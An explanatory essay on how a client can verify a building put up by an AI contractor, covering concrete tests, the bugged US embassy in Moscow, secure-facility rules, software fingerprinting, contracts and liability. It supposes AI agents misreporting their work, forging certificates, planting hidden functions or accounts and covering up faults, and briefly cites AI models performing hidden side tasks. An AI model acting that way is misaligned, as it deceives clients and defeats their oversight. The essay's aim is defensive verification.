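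Weak cores don't show whether the loggers were wrong or the contractor added water to the mix or left air in it. Cylinders taken from the truck can narrow this down, since sound cylinders and weak cores suggest that the trouble began after delivery. Cores drilled at 28 days might pass even if the props came out too early, because a cold slab will have gained some of the missing strength by then.

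Suppose instead that one logger shows −6°C on the first night. Frost can permanently weaken concrete that has only just set, so if the reading is true, cores from beside that logger should be weak. If they are as strong as the others, the logger probably failed. This check doesn't work if the contractor's software acts on the client's readings. If a logger reads too high, the software could switch off the heaters, and the false reading would lead to weak concrete. The contractor should control its heaters with its own sensors and have no access to the client's.

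## Searching for hidden additions and functions

Signed photographs and client-owned loggers protect evidence only about things the client has already decided to check, and acceptance criteria have the same limit. If one of the hypothetical hall's wall panels has the right steel, strong concrete and all four bolts, it will pass every test in the inspection plan even if it contains a microphone, because the plan includes no check for microphones.

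A search for hidden additions has no definite end, unlike a check that all 160 panel bolts are present, which ends at the last bolt. Each clean search makes a hidden addition less likely, but there is always another place to look or another kind of instrument to try. The addition may also be a function rather than an object. For example, a door program could work correctly but also open the doors for a code the client doesn't know about.

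### The American embassy in Moscow

In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange sites for new embassies, and in December 1972 they agreed on how to build them. According to *American Embassy Moscow*, a short official history by the U.S. Embassy in Moscow, the host country would do the site work, foundations and structure with its own materials. The owner would choose the materials for everything else, but only the interior of the top four floors was reserved for the owner's workers.

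American architects set the building's form and loads. A Soviet contractor did the detailed structural design and assembled the frame from precast columns, beams and floor planks. Soviet factories made these parts without American supervision, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987).

*Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (Hyde, 1990) lists three reasons from the State Department's internal documents for accepting this: Soviet labour might be cheaper, using American workers in Moscow would have meant allowing Soviet workers in Washington, and the Soviets had built all the other foreign embassies in Moscow. Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, also blamed the intelligence agencies for assuming that they could find and disable any bugs.

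Construction began in 1979. The next year, a KGB defector, Victor Sheymov, warned the Americans that the Soviets would put devices in the concrete and the steel beams. The United States had independent confirmation by 1982 but did not lock the Soviet workers out until August 1985, when the frame had been standing for three years.

Technicians searched the unheated building around the clock, in silence in case some of the bugs were live. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the Soviets had embedded listening devices throughout the structure, but the details stayed secret. Much of what has been published comes from *Soviets' elaborate bug network makes embassy 'listening device'* (Gertz, 1987), in which unnamed officials described cables inside columns, microphones in floor planks, and some 500 metal brick supports wired together as a network. ADST, an organisation that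 records diplomats' recollections, says investigators never worked out exactly where the bugs were or how they functioned.

Accounts of decoys are even less certain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012), Soviet workers mixed unconnected diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse scanners. The magazine credits congressional reports and State Department histories without saying which, and the Senate committee's 1987 report doesn't mention decoys. Some of the objects may just have been rubbish, which wastes a searcher's time as effectively as a decoy does. Time's *Fallout from the Scandal* reported that workers broke into one wall with pneumatic drills to reach a suspicious object and found an empty beer can.

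Removing the bugs was also difficult because many were in load-bearing parts of the building. Hyde wrote in *Embassy Moscow* (1990) that engineers had begun to worry about how much more they could safely remove.

The Senate committee recommended demolition in 1987. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary who studied the problem for the State Department, proposed rebuilding only the top three floors and adding a secure annex. *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated that demolishing everything above the basement and rebuilding would cost $270 million. Three alternatives ranged from $222 million to $336 million. Congress argued about these options for years.

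In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, unexpectedly gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans of the bugging system in the embassy building and a case of the devices. Strauss replied that if he used the building, people would assume the KGB had disclosed three-quarters of the bugs and kept quiet about the rest. A client would have the same difficulty with any builder's list of what it had hidden, because the client could not tell from the list whether it was complete.

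Russia agreed in 1992 to let Americans finish the embassy building with their own materials. The Americans took it down to the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse, using workers with security clearances and materials that armed guards escorted from Finland. The embassy opened in May 2000 and cost more than $370 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Nobody had proved that the lower floors were free of hidden devices, so the plan was to use them for public functions and less sensitive work.

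### The same building as a structure

During the search, Congress asked government engineers whether the building was structurally sound. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report to Congress on the Structural Assessment of the New U.S. Embassy* (1987) did not cover security and described fairly ordinary defects. Crews had not completely filled some joints between columns with grout and concrete, and had covered some of the gaps with a surface layer of concrete. The engineers found these gaps by drilling holes and looking in with a borescope, a thin viewing tube. In laboratory tests, copies of incomplete joints were up to 56% weaker than complete ones.

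The materials were generally good. Drilled concrete cores were stronger than specified, and tests of the steel gave no sign of substandard metal. The National Bureau of Standards called the defects "modest in scale and fully correctable" and estimated the repairs at $1,464,000 at Washington prices.

The plan to get rid of the bugs was estimated at $270 million, more than 180 times as much. The comparison is rough, since that plan replaced nearly the whole building and the estimate came three years later. But conformity tests clearly couldn't have revealed the larger problem, because a concrete core crushes at the same load whether or not there is a microphone half a metre away.

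### How the Soviets built in Washington

The Soviets were much more careful with their own embassy in Washington. *The Secrets of Mount Alto* (Kessler, 1987) reports that they found American bugs in several places, including a toilet partition delivered to the site, and from then on insisted on inspecting all building material as it arrived.

| | Soviet embassy in Washington | American embassy in Moscow |
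|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Cast on site, under Soviet eyes | Precast in Soviet factories without American supervision |
| Materials | Inspected before use, with work stopped if there were doubts | Inspected less strictly, so as not to slow the job |
| People watching | About 30 for 100 workers | 20 to 30 for 600 to 800 workers |
| Room names on drawings | "Office area" | Nearly every office named by use |
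| Cameras | Many, inside and outside | Soon disabled by "mishaps" |

The table uses the Senate committee's count of about one Soviet observer for every three workers and one American observer for every 20 to 40. Kessler reports only eight Soviet observers, so the difference may have been smaller.

According to Kessler, the Soviets spent an extra $50,000 X-raying the structural steel and $180,000 taking apart and reassembling windows and door frames. These two checks cost $230,000, or about 0.35% of the embassy's $65 million cost. The Soviets also insisted on solid marble two inches thick, because someone could have hidden a bug in the glue behind the usual thin slabs. The $230,000 excludes the thicker marble and the observers' wages, but it was still small compared with what the Americans later spent in Moscow.

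The Soviets had good reason to suspect that their facilities were bugged. Schneier's *Cold War Bugging of Soviet Facilities* describes American bugs in plaster, window frames, wooden beams and foundations. Inspectors who found a few of these bugs couldn't conclude that they had found them all.

### Secure construction today

American practice now looks much more like the Soviet approach. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) are public rules for rooms that hold the government's most sensitive intelligence. The strictest rules apply to rooms built abroad.

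People with top-secret clearances, trained in both surveillance and building trades, watch any workers without clearances. They must be present when workers fill trenches. On sites outside embassy control, the rules normally require Americans with clearances to close the walls, tape the boards and paint. This makes sense because the person who closes a wall has the last chance to put something in it.

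Buyers can get easily inspected materials from ordinary American suppliers. If they have to buy something locally that they can't see inside, they choose at random among the available suppliers, typically three or more, without giving notice or mentioning the secure room. They take what is on the shelf and avoid going back to the same shop. If an escort loses sight of material in transit, nobody may use it in the room. Approved materials stay in a locked, guarded store until the crew needs them.

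Staff may also pick materials for the secure room at random from general deliveries. Unless they can inspect each piece, they may take at most 25% of the materials in higher-threat countries and 35% elsewhere. The rules don't explain these limits, but they may be meant to force a supplier to plant more bugs, which would make them easier to find. Suppose 100 floor planks arrive and staff choose 25 for the secure room. If one plank is bugged, it has a 25% chance of ending up there. To have a 95% chance of getting at least one bug into the room, the supplier would have to bug ten planks, and the client could check for bugs by breaking open some of the 75 left over.

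In the highest-threat countries, specialists must also search a new room for surveillance devices. A 2025 revision of the rules added a requirement for radio shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors, according to *Leasing SCIF Space*, a law firm's briefing (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025). Shielding helps even if the search fails, because a hidden transmitter is of little use if its signal can't get out. Shielding is expensive, though, and Stolley and colleagues expect many existing rooms to need complete rebuilding.

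### Checking a nuclear plant against its declared design

The embassy rules work largely by keeping untrusted builders away from the sensitive parts. A client using an AI contractor can't fully copy this, because it would have to exclude the builder it hired. Security clearances don't suit AI contractors well either, since they depend on a person's history and an AI model may be only a few weeks old.

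The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has a more suitable model. States give it design information about their nuclear plants under their safeguards agreements, and in 1992 its board asked them to start doing so as soon as they decide to build. Inspectors then compare the plant with the declared design during construction and later, although the agency doesn't choose the builder or buy the concrete.

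Nuclear inspectors check that a plant's design information is correct and complete. If the drawings of a fuel-reprocessing plant show six pipes leaving a tank, finding all six shows that the drawings are correct. A seventh pipe would make them incomplete, and it might carry plutonium solution around the instruments meant to measure it. Inspectors can trace pipes much more easily before thick concrete and radiation close off the area. They also have to return over the life of the plant, because the operator could add a pipe later.

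Whitlock (2024) describes a voluntary practice called safeguards by design, in which a plant's planners discuss inspection needs with the IAEA from early on. The client for the hall could similarly ask the design checker to route cables where an inspector can follow them from end to end.

### Searching the hypothetical hall

Most additions the client didn't order in an AI-built hall would probably have an innocent explanation. The robots might use radio beacons to find their position, and a few could end up behind the wallboards. An agent might leave test wiring in a ceiling or forget to delete a maintenance account. The client still needs to find these additions, because an intruder could use the account even if it was left by mistake.

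To find additions, the inspector should check that every part in the hall is on the approved parts list, as well as doing the ordinary check that every listed part is present. If the list has 640 cables, there should be 1,280 cable ends. If the inspector counts 1,284, there may be two extra cables, and someone has to trace them before the wallboards go on. The inspector should count temporary equipment separately to confirm, for example, that all 60 beacons the robots brought in have been removed.

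Measuring power can help too. When an electrician has switched off every listed device on a circuit, a hidden device drawing 5 watts should show on a sensitive meter. A device that uses only a thousandth of a watt could instead run on a battery for ten years with

0.001 × 87,600 hours ≈ 88 watt-hours,

which is about what a large laptop battery holds. Some devices need no power supply at all. Hyde quotes the diplomat George Kennan on a bug inside a carved wooden seal at the American ambassador's house in Moscow. A signal from outside the building switched it on, and at other times it was almost impossible to detect.

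A one-hour radio survey has only about a 4% chance of catching a hidden transmitter that sends for one second a day. The client should therefore leave receivers in the building for several weeks and investigate any signal that doesn't match an approved device.

A crane scale could reveal that a wall panel is hollow, but it won't detect a 200-gram transmitter. Radar may show metal that isn't in the drawing, unless a steel bar is in the way. If inspectors scan ten of the 40 panels and only one is bugged, they have only a 25% chance of scanning it. If four are bugged, they have a 70% chance of scanning at least one.

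Checking for hidden additions is cheaper before the concrete is poured. The inspector who visits the factory to check the steel can also look in each mould for anything that isn't on the drawing, which takes a few minutes per panel. If the panels are interchangeable, the client can also assign their positions at random after delivery. For example, if four of 40 panels surround a control room, a contractor that bugged one panel would have only a 10% chance of it ending up there.

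### Control software and network traffic

The client should install the hall's control software from its own copy. The contractor hands over the human-readable source code, and the client's programmers build the program from it on their own computers. They install the program, then read it back from each controller and compare its digital fingerprint with that of their copy. This catches a substituted program but not a hidden function in the source code.

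Commissioning tests are very unlikely to find a hidden function that waits for a secret command. A 64-bit command has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a tester who tried a million every second would need roughly 585,000 years to get through them, so somebody has to read the code. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer can read 20,000 lines in 100 hours, but 500,000 lines would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. An AI agent can easily write the longer program, so the client should limit the length of the code in advance. A second AI from another developer can help with the reading, although it may overlook the same things as the first.

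Because reviewers will miss some functions, the client should also limit what the software can do. A simple thermostat with no connection to the control system can start the backup fans if the hall gets too hot. Every door the system locks should open from inside with a mechanical handle.

Equipment such as pumps and network switches comes with software that the client usually can't rebuild. The client should ask the manufacturer directly for the correct version and its fingerprint, and replace any equipment whose software doesn't match.

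The client can then measure how much data the system sends. A pump or fan controller that sends a 200-byte reading every ten seconds produces 8,640 readings a day, or about 1.7 megabytes. If one controller sends 40 megabytes in a day, somebody has to explain the rest. The client's own network equipment should allow only the connections on an approved list and record any other attempts. The monitoring should last at least a month and include a software update and a simulated breakdown, because some functions run only during such events.

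Suspicious network traffic is stronger evidence of a hidden function than the absence of such traffic is evidence that there is none. A dormant function sends nothing, a hidden radio bypasses the network, and a program could hide stolen data inside ordinary readings.

Remote access needs a physical control. The contractor may have a good reason to connect, such as diagnosing a faulty chiller. The client can keep the outside cable unplugged, plug it in for an hour when the contractor asks, and record the session. Afterwards, the client compares the software's fingerprint with the approved one again.

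### When a search is worth the money

The Moscow case shows what a determined intelligence service can do when it controls a builder, but it isn't evidence that an AI contractor would hide anything on its own initiative. The nearest evidence for that comes from software, such as the Anthropic model that was good at hidden side tasks and the message board that OpenAI's agents set up. Neither case involved construction, and the client can't use them to estimate the probability that its hall contains something hidden.

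A person who exploits the AI contractor may be a more realistic threat than the contractor itself. Someone who broke into its design system could add the same maintenance account to every hall it builds, and the contractor's own agents might not detect it. The searches for the hall would work equally well whether a person or the AI added the account.

Without a probability, the client can still work out how likely a hidden addition would have to be to justify a search. Suppose a thorough search costs $400,000 and finds 60% of hidden additions, and that an undiscovered one would cost the client $100 million. The search pays for itself if the chance of an addition is above

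400,000 ÷ (0.6 × 100,000,000) ≈ 0.7%.

For a warehouse where the loss would be only $1 million, the chance would have to be above 67% to justify a thorough search, and hardly anyone would believe it is that high. Such a search is therefore reasonable for a hall that holds valuable AI models or medical records, or for a building where a hostile control system could injure people.

Almost any client can afford to count cables before the walls are closed, count the robots' beacons as they leave the site, install its own copy of the software and block unlisted connections. Scanning every panel, shielding rooms and keeping trained observers on site day and night make sense only where the possible loss is very large.

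Hyde admitted in 1990 that nobody could guarantee that even a new embassy, built with every precaution, would be free of bugs. The client for the hall should therefore put its most sensitive equipment in the rooms it has searched most thoroughly, and plan its work in the other rooms as if somebody might be listening.

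## Payment, rejection and defects found after handover

A client that finds a short bar or an unlisted cable needs the power to act on it. The contract gives the client that power, which is greatest before payment.

### Paying for verified stages

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the US government's purchasing rulebook. Under the FAR's *Payments under Fixed-Price Construction Contracts* (2014), the government pays monthly, or more often, for work that meets the contract's quality standards. With each request, the contractor certifies that it is charging only for work that meets those standards. An AI contractor can produce that certificate in a second, so the client should base payment on its own evidence.

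FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, publishes standard contracts, including an edition for projects financed by development banks. Under its *Conditions of Contract for Construction* (2010), an Engineer administers the contract for the client and prepares any records used to measure work for payment. If the contractor doesn't come to check those records, they are accepted as accurate. This arrangement would suit the hypothetical hall, which we will suppose costs $40 million.

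| Stage of the hypothetical hall | Share of the price | What the client's side must have before it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 120 piles | 10% | Sonic logs of every pile, and load tests on the ones the client picked |
| 20 pours | 40%, or $800,000 each | The inspector's release, the coupler readings and the 28-day strength result |
| 40 wall panels | 15% | Factory inspection records and the bolt checks |
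| Cooling, power and control system | 25% | The four-hour cooling test, and software that matches the client's copy |
| Completion | 10% | Checked as-built records, and repair of every listed defect |

Concrete strength results take 28 days, so for an $800,000 pour the client could pay $600,000 when the concrete is placed and the remaining $200,000 when the laboratory reports the results. If the client's own inspectors delay a payment, the client should pay interest so that the contractor doesn't bear the cost of the delay.

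Many clients also hold back part of each payment until the contractor has corrected its faults. The FAR caps this retained money at 10% and, until the work is nearly complete, allows it only when progress is unsatisfactory. The rule behind the clause, *Progress payments under construction contracts*, says officials should not use retained money as "a substitute for good contract management". The Department of Veterans Affairs has its own version of the clause, *Payments Under Fixed-Price Construction Contracts (Without NAS-CPM)* (2018), which expressly lets officials hold back money for deficient work. On the hall, 10% would be $4 million. That might pay to replace half of the wall panels, which cost $6 million in all, but it probably wouldn't pay to correct faulty steel in all 20 pours.

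For larger losses the client needs a performance bond, in which a bank or insurer (the surety) promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the contractor fails to do what it agreed. A FAR clause on demolition makes any surety liable along with the contractor for repair costs, to the extent the contract specifies. Bonds matter more with an AI contractor, which may lease its robots and own little. A surety that stands to lose millions will want to know how often the contractor's agents misreport their work. If no surety will issue a bond at a reasonable price, the client should find out why. The client should also confirm the bond directly with the surety, because an agent could forge a bond as easily as a mill certificate.

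### Opening up and rejecting work

FIDIC's terms require the contractor to notify the Engineer before it covers any work. If it gives no notice, it has to uncover the work and restore it at its own cost, even if the work is sound. Even after notice, the Engineer can order extra tests, and the contractor pays for them if the work fails.

Under the FAR's *Inspection of Construction* (1996), the US government may tear out finished work to examine it at any time before accepting the whole project. The contractor pays for the examination and rebuilding if the work is materially defective through its own fault or a subcontractor's. If the work is sound, the government pays and extends the deadline if the examination caused a delay.

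If the client opens up ten of the hall's couplers at $8,000 each and finds one bad bar, the two sides could argue over whether the contractor owes $8,000 or $80,000. The contract should settle this in advance, preferably by making the contractor pay for all ten and for the wider search that follows.

Under FIDIC, the Engineer rejects work by giving notice with reasons, and the contractor must promptly correct it and pay any extra cost of retesting. If the contractor ignores an order to replace the work, the client can hire someone else at the contractor's expense. The Engineer can give that order even if the work passed an earlier test, so an inspector's mistaken release doesn't bind the client. The FAR lets the government keep defective work at a lower price when that is in the public interest. A discount is reasonable for a badly finished wall but not for defective couplers at the feet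 of the main columns.

Some standard terms count the client's silence as agreement, which is risky with an AI contractor. Under FIDIC's contract, if the Engineer misses a scheduled test, the contractor may run it alone and its readings count as accurate. Perry (2023), in *Quality Testing and Defects*, a set of FIDIC training slides, adds that if the Engineer doesn't answer a request for a handover certificate within 28 days, the client is treated as having taken over the building, provided the work substantially meets the contract. These terms fairly protect builders from slow clients, but an AI contractor could send 300 notices in a night, and overlooking just one could count as agreement. The contract should cap the number of notices per day, charge the client for late replies, and state that silence never means approval.

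### Liability after handover

FIDIC's standard period for reporting defects is 12 months from completion, according to Perry. The client can extend it by up to two years if a defect makes the building unusable. If the parties dispute a defect's cause, the Engineer can order the contractor to search for it, and the contractor pays if it is responsible for the defect. With an AI contractor, the client should also have its own engineer search, because the contractor's findings would be another report on its own work.

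When the US government accepts construction work, its acceptance is final except for fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, warranty claims and latent defects, meaning those that a reasonable inspection at handover would not have shown. An AI contractor could weaken the exception for latent defects by handing over too much data. If one of 2,000 photographs shows a bar that is too short, the contractor may argue that the client could have seen it, so the defect was never latent. The contract should treat the client as knowing about a defect only if the contractor pointed it out.

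French law protects the client for much longer. Under French Business Law's translation of *Article 1792 of the French Civil Code*, a builder is liable for damage that threatens a building's solidity or makes it unfit for use, unless the builder proves an outside cause. The liability ends ten years after acceptance, according to French Business Law's *Article 1792-4-1 of the French Civil Code*. The client doesn't have to prove fault, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Ten-Year Rule*. Not having to prove fault would help greatly with an AI contractor, because it is often impossible to tell why an agent went wrong.

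Builders in France must insure this liability before work starts, and the cover continues if they go bankrupt. Service-Public's *Manufacturers' ten-year guarantee* (2024), a French government guide, gives the penalty for not insuring as up to six months in prison, a €75,000 fine or both. The policy covers only the types of work the builder declared, so a client should ask the insurer in writing whether it covers a building that AI agents designed and robots assembled. The guarantee excludes subcontractors because they have no contract with the client. A company that only supplied the contractor's AI model would probably be excluded for the same reason.

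### When cheating pays

These terms also affect whether a contractor has a reason to cheat. Suppose cheating would gain it g, the client would catch it with probability p, and getting caught would cost it L in repairs, withheld payments and lost future work. Cheating doesn't pay if

g < p × L.

If inferior couplers would save the contractor $100,000 and the client has a 25% chance of noticing, then L must exceed

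100,000 ÷ 0.25 = $400,000.

The chance of detection depends on the client's sampling. If p were only 7%, L would have to exceed about $1.4 million.

L includes only what the contractor can lose. A $2 million penalty deters a company with $300,000 in assets little more than a $300,000 penalty would. Money the client has retained is therefore a better deterrent than a large penalty the contractor couldn't pay. A bond mainly ensures that the client gets paid, although a contractor that causes a claim may struggle to get another bond.

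Clients can deter cheating more cheaply if they share what they find. Suppose the contractor uses the same inferior couplers in ten halls, and each client independently has a 25% chance of noticing. If the clients keep quiet, the contractor has to face a loss of more than $400,000 at each hall. If one discovery leads all ten to check and find the couplers, the chance of exposure is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%,

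and a loss of about $106,000 per hall is enough.

These measures influence the firm behind the AI, because the firm has money, owners and a reputation, but they may not influence the agent that orders the couplers. The agent owns nothing, may never have seen the contract, and does what its training and instructions lead it to do. The firm could tell the agent about the penalty, but an agent that tries to avoid penalties might hide faults better. The client has to rely on the firm to change its agents, and has to measure the work itself to find out whether the firm succeeded.

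The condition also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, because a firm that makes one hasn't weighed a gain against a risk. A large L may persuade the firm to spend more on quality control, but it also gives a firm that discovers its own mistake a reason to keep quiet. Admitting a mistake should therefore cost much less than getting caught. Under the FAR's mild version of this, a contractor that discovers it has charged for defective work must tell the government and pay interest at the Treasury bill rate until it corrects the work or deducts the money from a later payment request. On $1 million at 4% a year, 60 days of interest comes to about $6,600. For the hall, a contractor that reports a fault before the client finds it could pay only for the repair.

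### Who is liable when no licensed person did the work

FIDIC's terms make the contractor pay for defects in its design, materials and workmanship, whether a worker or a language model made the mistake. Under French law, liability likewise falls on a person or a company, not on an AI agent. The client can therefore claim for most defects from the firm that signed the contract.

Regulation in 2026 adds little to this, and none of the rules described here decides who pays for a defect such as a cracked slab. Samsami reports that in July the European Union postponed the main duties for high-risk AI until December 2027 at the earliest, and those duties would not cover structural design anyway. American licensing law applies to the engineer who takes charge of a design, not to the software. The American Society of Civil Engineers has a policy, which is not law, that AI can't replace a licensed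 engineer's judgment. Since March, the surveyors' body RICS has required its members to keep registers of AI risks. European contractors, who have an obvious interest, have argued against new layers of liability where existing law is enforced and human experts can trace what the AI did.

An engineer who signs drawings without understanding them may lose their licence, but few individuals could pay to rebuild a $40 million hall. The client should therefore contract with a company that has real assets and accepts its agents' actions as its own. The contract should also name a licensed engineer for each part of the design.

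Two of FIDIC's staffing terms are worth keeping. One requires the contractor to supply enough qualified people to supervise the work, and an AI contractor may ask to delete this term. The other lets the Engineer require the contractor to remove any person who works negligently. For the hall, this power should also cover any AI model or software version.

### The warning at Hung Hom

The defects at Hung Hom came to light because a subcontractor complained, though the public didn't hear about them for more than 16 months. Jason Poon, who ran China Technology, the subcontractor that placed the concrete, emailed Leighton's project director on 6 January 2017 during an argument over payments. He wrote that workers had cut the threads off bars and set them against damaged couplers so that they looked connected, and that his company's photographs had shown him the extent of the problem.

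Leighton's head of engineering had one week to investigate and write a report. Hartmann and Hansford found that nobody tried to contact Poon or his employees, so nobody saw the photographs. The report mostly reviewed the site's procedures, but Poon had complained that workers ignored them. In February, the railway company MTRCL concluded in its own report that the steel complied, although the report's author knew some records were missing. Nobody had specifically told the author about cut threads, and MTRCL apparently didn't contact China Technology either.

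The commercial dispute resumed that September. Poon repeated his warning and emailed Hong Kong's transport secretary. The next day, he and Leighton signed an agreement to end their contract, and he signed a confidentiality agreement. Two days later, he told the government that the matter was resolved. He later testified that Leighton had persuaded him to destroy the photographs, which Leighton denied. Press reports followed in May 2018.

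There were reasons to doubt Poon. He had money at stake, he had poured concrete over the joints himself, and in 2017 he put the number of bad couplers at over 30,000. At the inquiry, he estimated that workers had cut about 5% of the bars, which was still more than the inquiry found. But when investigators later sampled the couplers, they found that poor workmanship in the joints was a real problem. Hartmann and Hansford could not understand how Leighton had dismissed such serious allegations so easily.

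A client that gets a warning like this should contact the sender the same day, copy the evidence and then measure the work. It can consider the sender's motives later. The contract should also bar the contractor from using confidentiality agreements to keep safety defects secret.

### Who would speak up on a site with few people

Suppose 100 workers on an ordinary site could notice a fault, and each has only a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

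1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

With five people on site, the chance of an unplanned warning is about 10%. Real workers often share reasons for keeping quiet, as they did on the sites of Aneha's weak buildings in Japan, so the first figure is probably too high. But a client that replaces 100 workers with robots still loses most of that chance.

The best replacement is probably resident staff who work for the client and are free to walk around the site without a checklist. Keeping one on site at all hours takes about five people, who at $120,000 each would cost $600,000 a year, or 1.5% of the hall's price. The client should move them between projects, because they can become too friendly with the contractor, as MTRCL's inspectors did at Hung Hom.

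A reporting line costs almost nothing, and tip-offs exposed both the Aneha and Korean reactor cable frauds. For the hall, the client should give the line's number to truck drivers, electricians, robot technicians and staff at the panel factory. Calls should go to the client or its lender, not to the contractor. But because so few people are on site, a lack of calls is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

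The client can also require the contractor's agents to report faults by other agents. This is a useful addition to resident staff but a poor substitute for them. An agent can read every log overnight, has no job to lose and could send its report straight to the client. But it may miss the same faults as the agent that did the work, or copy its shortcuts, and the contractor can change its instructions. It may also raise so many false alarms that people stop reading them. The client should check each report with its own instruments, and should sometimes plant an error in a log to see whether any agent reports it.

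### After the first defect

Suppose the inspector samples eight couplers in pour 9 of the hall and finds two short bars. The pour stays closed while inspectors measure all 100. The client should also have the robots' settings and logs copied at once, because a software update could erase evidence of the cause.

Pours 1 to 8 contain about 800 couplers under concrete. Suppose the logs show that the faulty software version tightened 300 of them. Opening 28 of those 300 at random would cost $224,000 and, if 10% of the 300 are bad, would give a 95% chance of finding at least one bad coupler. The client should open a few of the other 500 as well, in case the logs are wrong.

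The design checker then recalculates the structure assuming weaker joints. If the structure has enough spare strength, the client can leave the joints alone and claim a price reduction. Otherwise, the contractor has to replace or strengthen them. At Hung Hom, the options included drilling in new bars, thickening slabs and adding walls or columns. After any repair, the client should repeat the tests whose results the repair could change.

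The same builder's other projects need checking too. On 11 November 2026, a century-old apartment building in Brooklyn collapsed into a neighbouring excavation, killing eight people. *NYC inspectors shut down 36 jobsites linked to fatal Flatbush building collapse* (Brand, 2026) reports that the approved plans called for steel bracing around the excavation except beside the building that fell. New York's Department of Buildings had not announced a cause by 1 December. It visited 167 other sites because they shared an engineering firm, an inspection agency, a demolition contractor, a site superintendent or another member of the project team with the excavation.

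Inspectors issued stop-work orders at 36 of the 167 sites, or 22%, for a total of 41 orders. They found no structural hazard that posed an imminent danger, and have since lifted most of the orders (Phillips, 2026, *NYC DOB wraps inspection of 167 jobsites tied to Brooklyn building collapse*). Seven sites had problems similar to what may have happened in Brooklyn, namely damage to neighbouring buildings or unsafe or unapproved excavation. An earlier sweep, after columns buckled in a Manhattan office conversion, found lapses at 19 of 180 sites, or 11% (Brand, 2026, *Safety blitz finds lapses at 19 NYC jobsites*). Neither sweep included a random group of unconnected sites, so these figures don't show whether the linked sites were worse than average. A client that widens its own search should include a few unconnected items for comparison.

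This kind of search is more urgent when robots at every site share an AI model, because they may all be repeating the same fault and covering it up. With 50 halls under construction and one pour a week at each, the robots would bury more than 14,000 couplers in the 20 days between the Brooklyn collapse and the results of the sweep.

An AI contractor should keep a register of which model and software version did which work on each project. When it finds a fault, it should have to warn every affected client within a day and pause the same operation on all projects until someone has checked it.

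The register also has to cover more than one contractor. New York left out projects by the concrete firm that employed the three workers killed in the collapse, because the firm was only a subcontractor on the Brooklyn job. A search by contractor's name could similarly miss projects that used the same faulty AI model, if the developer had also sold it to other builders. The developer should have to warn all of them.

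### Defects that last for decades

Some defects remain after all of these remedies have expired. Champlain Towers South, an apartment building in Surfside, Florida, was about 40 years old when part of it collapsed in June 2021, killing 98 people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published its technical findings in June 2026. According to Engineering News-Record's *NIST Report Details How Design, Construction Flaws Led to Surfside Condo Collapse*, the building had lacked adequate safety margins from the start. Its design was deficient, and the builders had departed from it. Added loads and corrosion then weakened it further.

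The failure began weeks before the collapse, when two columns broke through the pool deck slab they supported, which is called punching shear. The building had stood for four decades by then, so a client can conclude little from the fact that a new hall stays up.

A ten-year guarantee would have expired about 30 years before the collapse. According to the law firm CMS, France's highest civil court has ruled that the guarantee also covers a defect that isn't yet serious but is certain to become so within the ten years. But if the hall's robots leave 25 millimetres of concrete over the steel instead of 50, rust might not start for 39 years, and the guarantee wouldn't cover the damage.

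The client should have an engineer inspect the hall shortly before each right expires, for example in the eleventh month and the ninth year. The client should also keep the design, the coupler readings and the list of untested parts for as long as the building stands, and pass them on to any buyer. By the time a crack appears, the contractor may have closed and nobody may be able to run the AI model that designed the hall.
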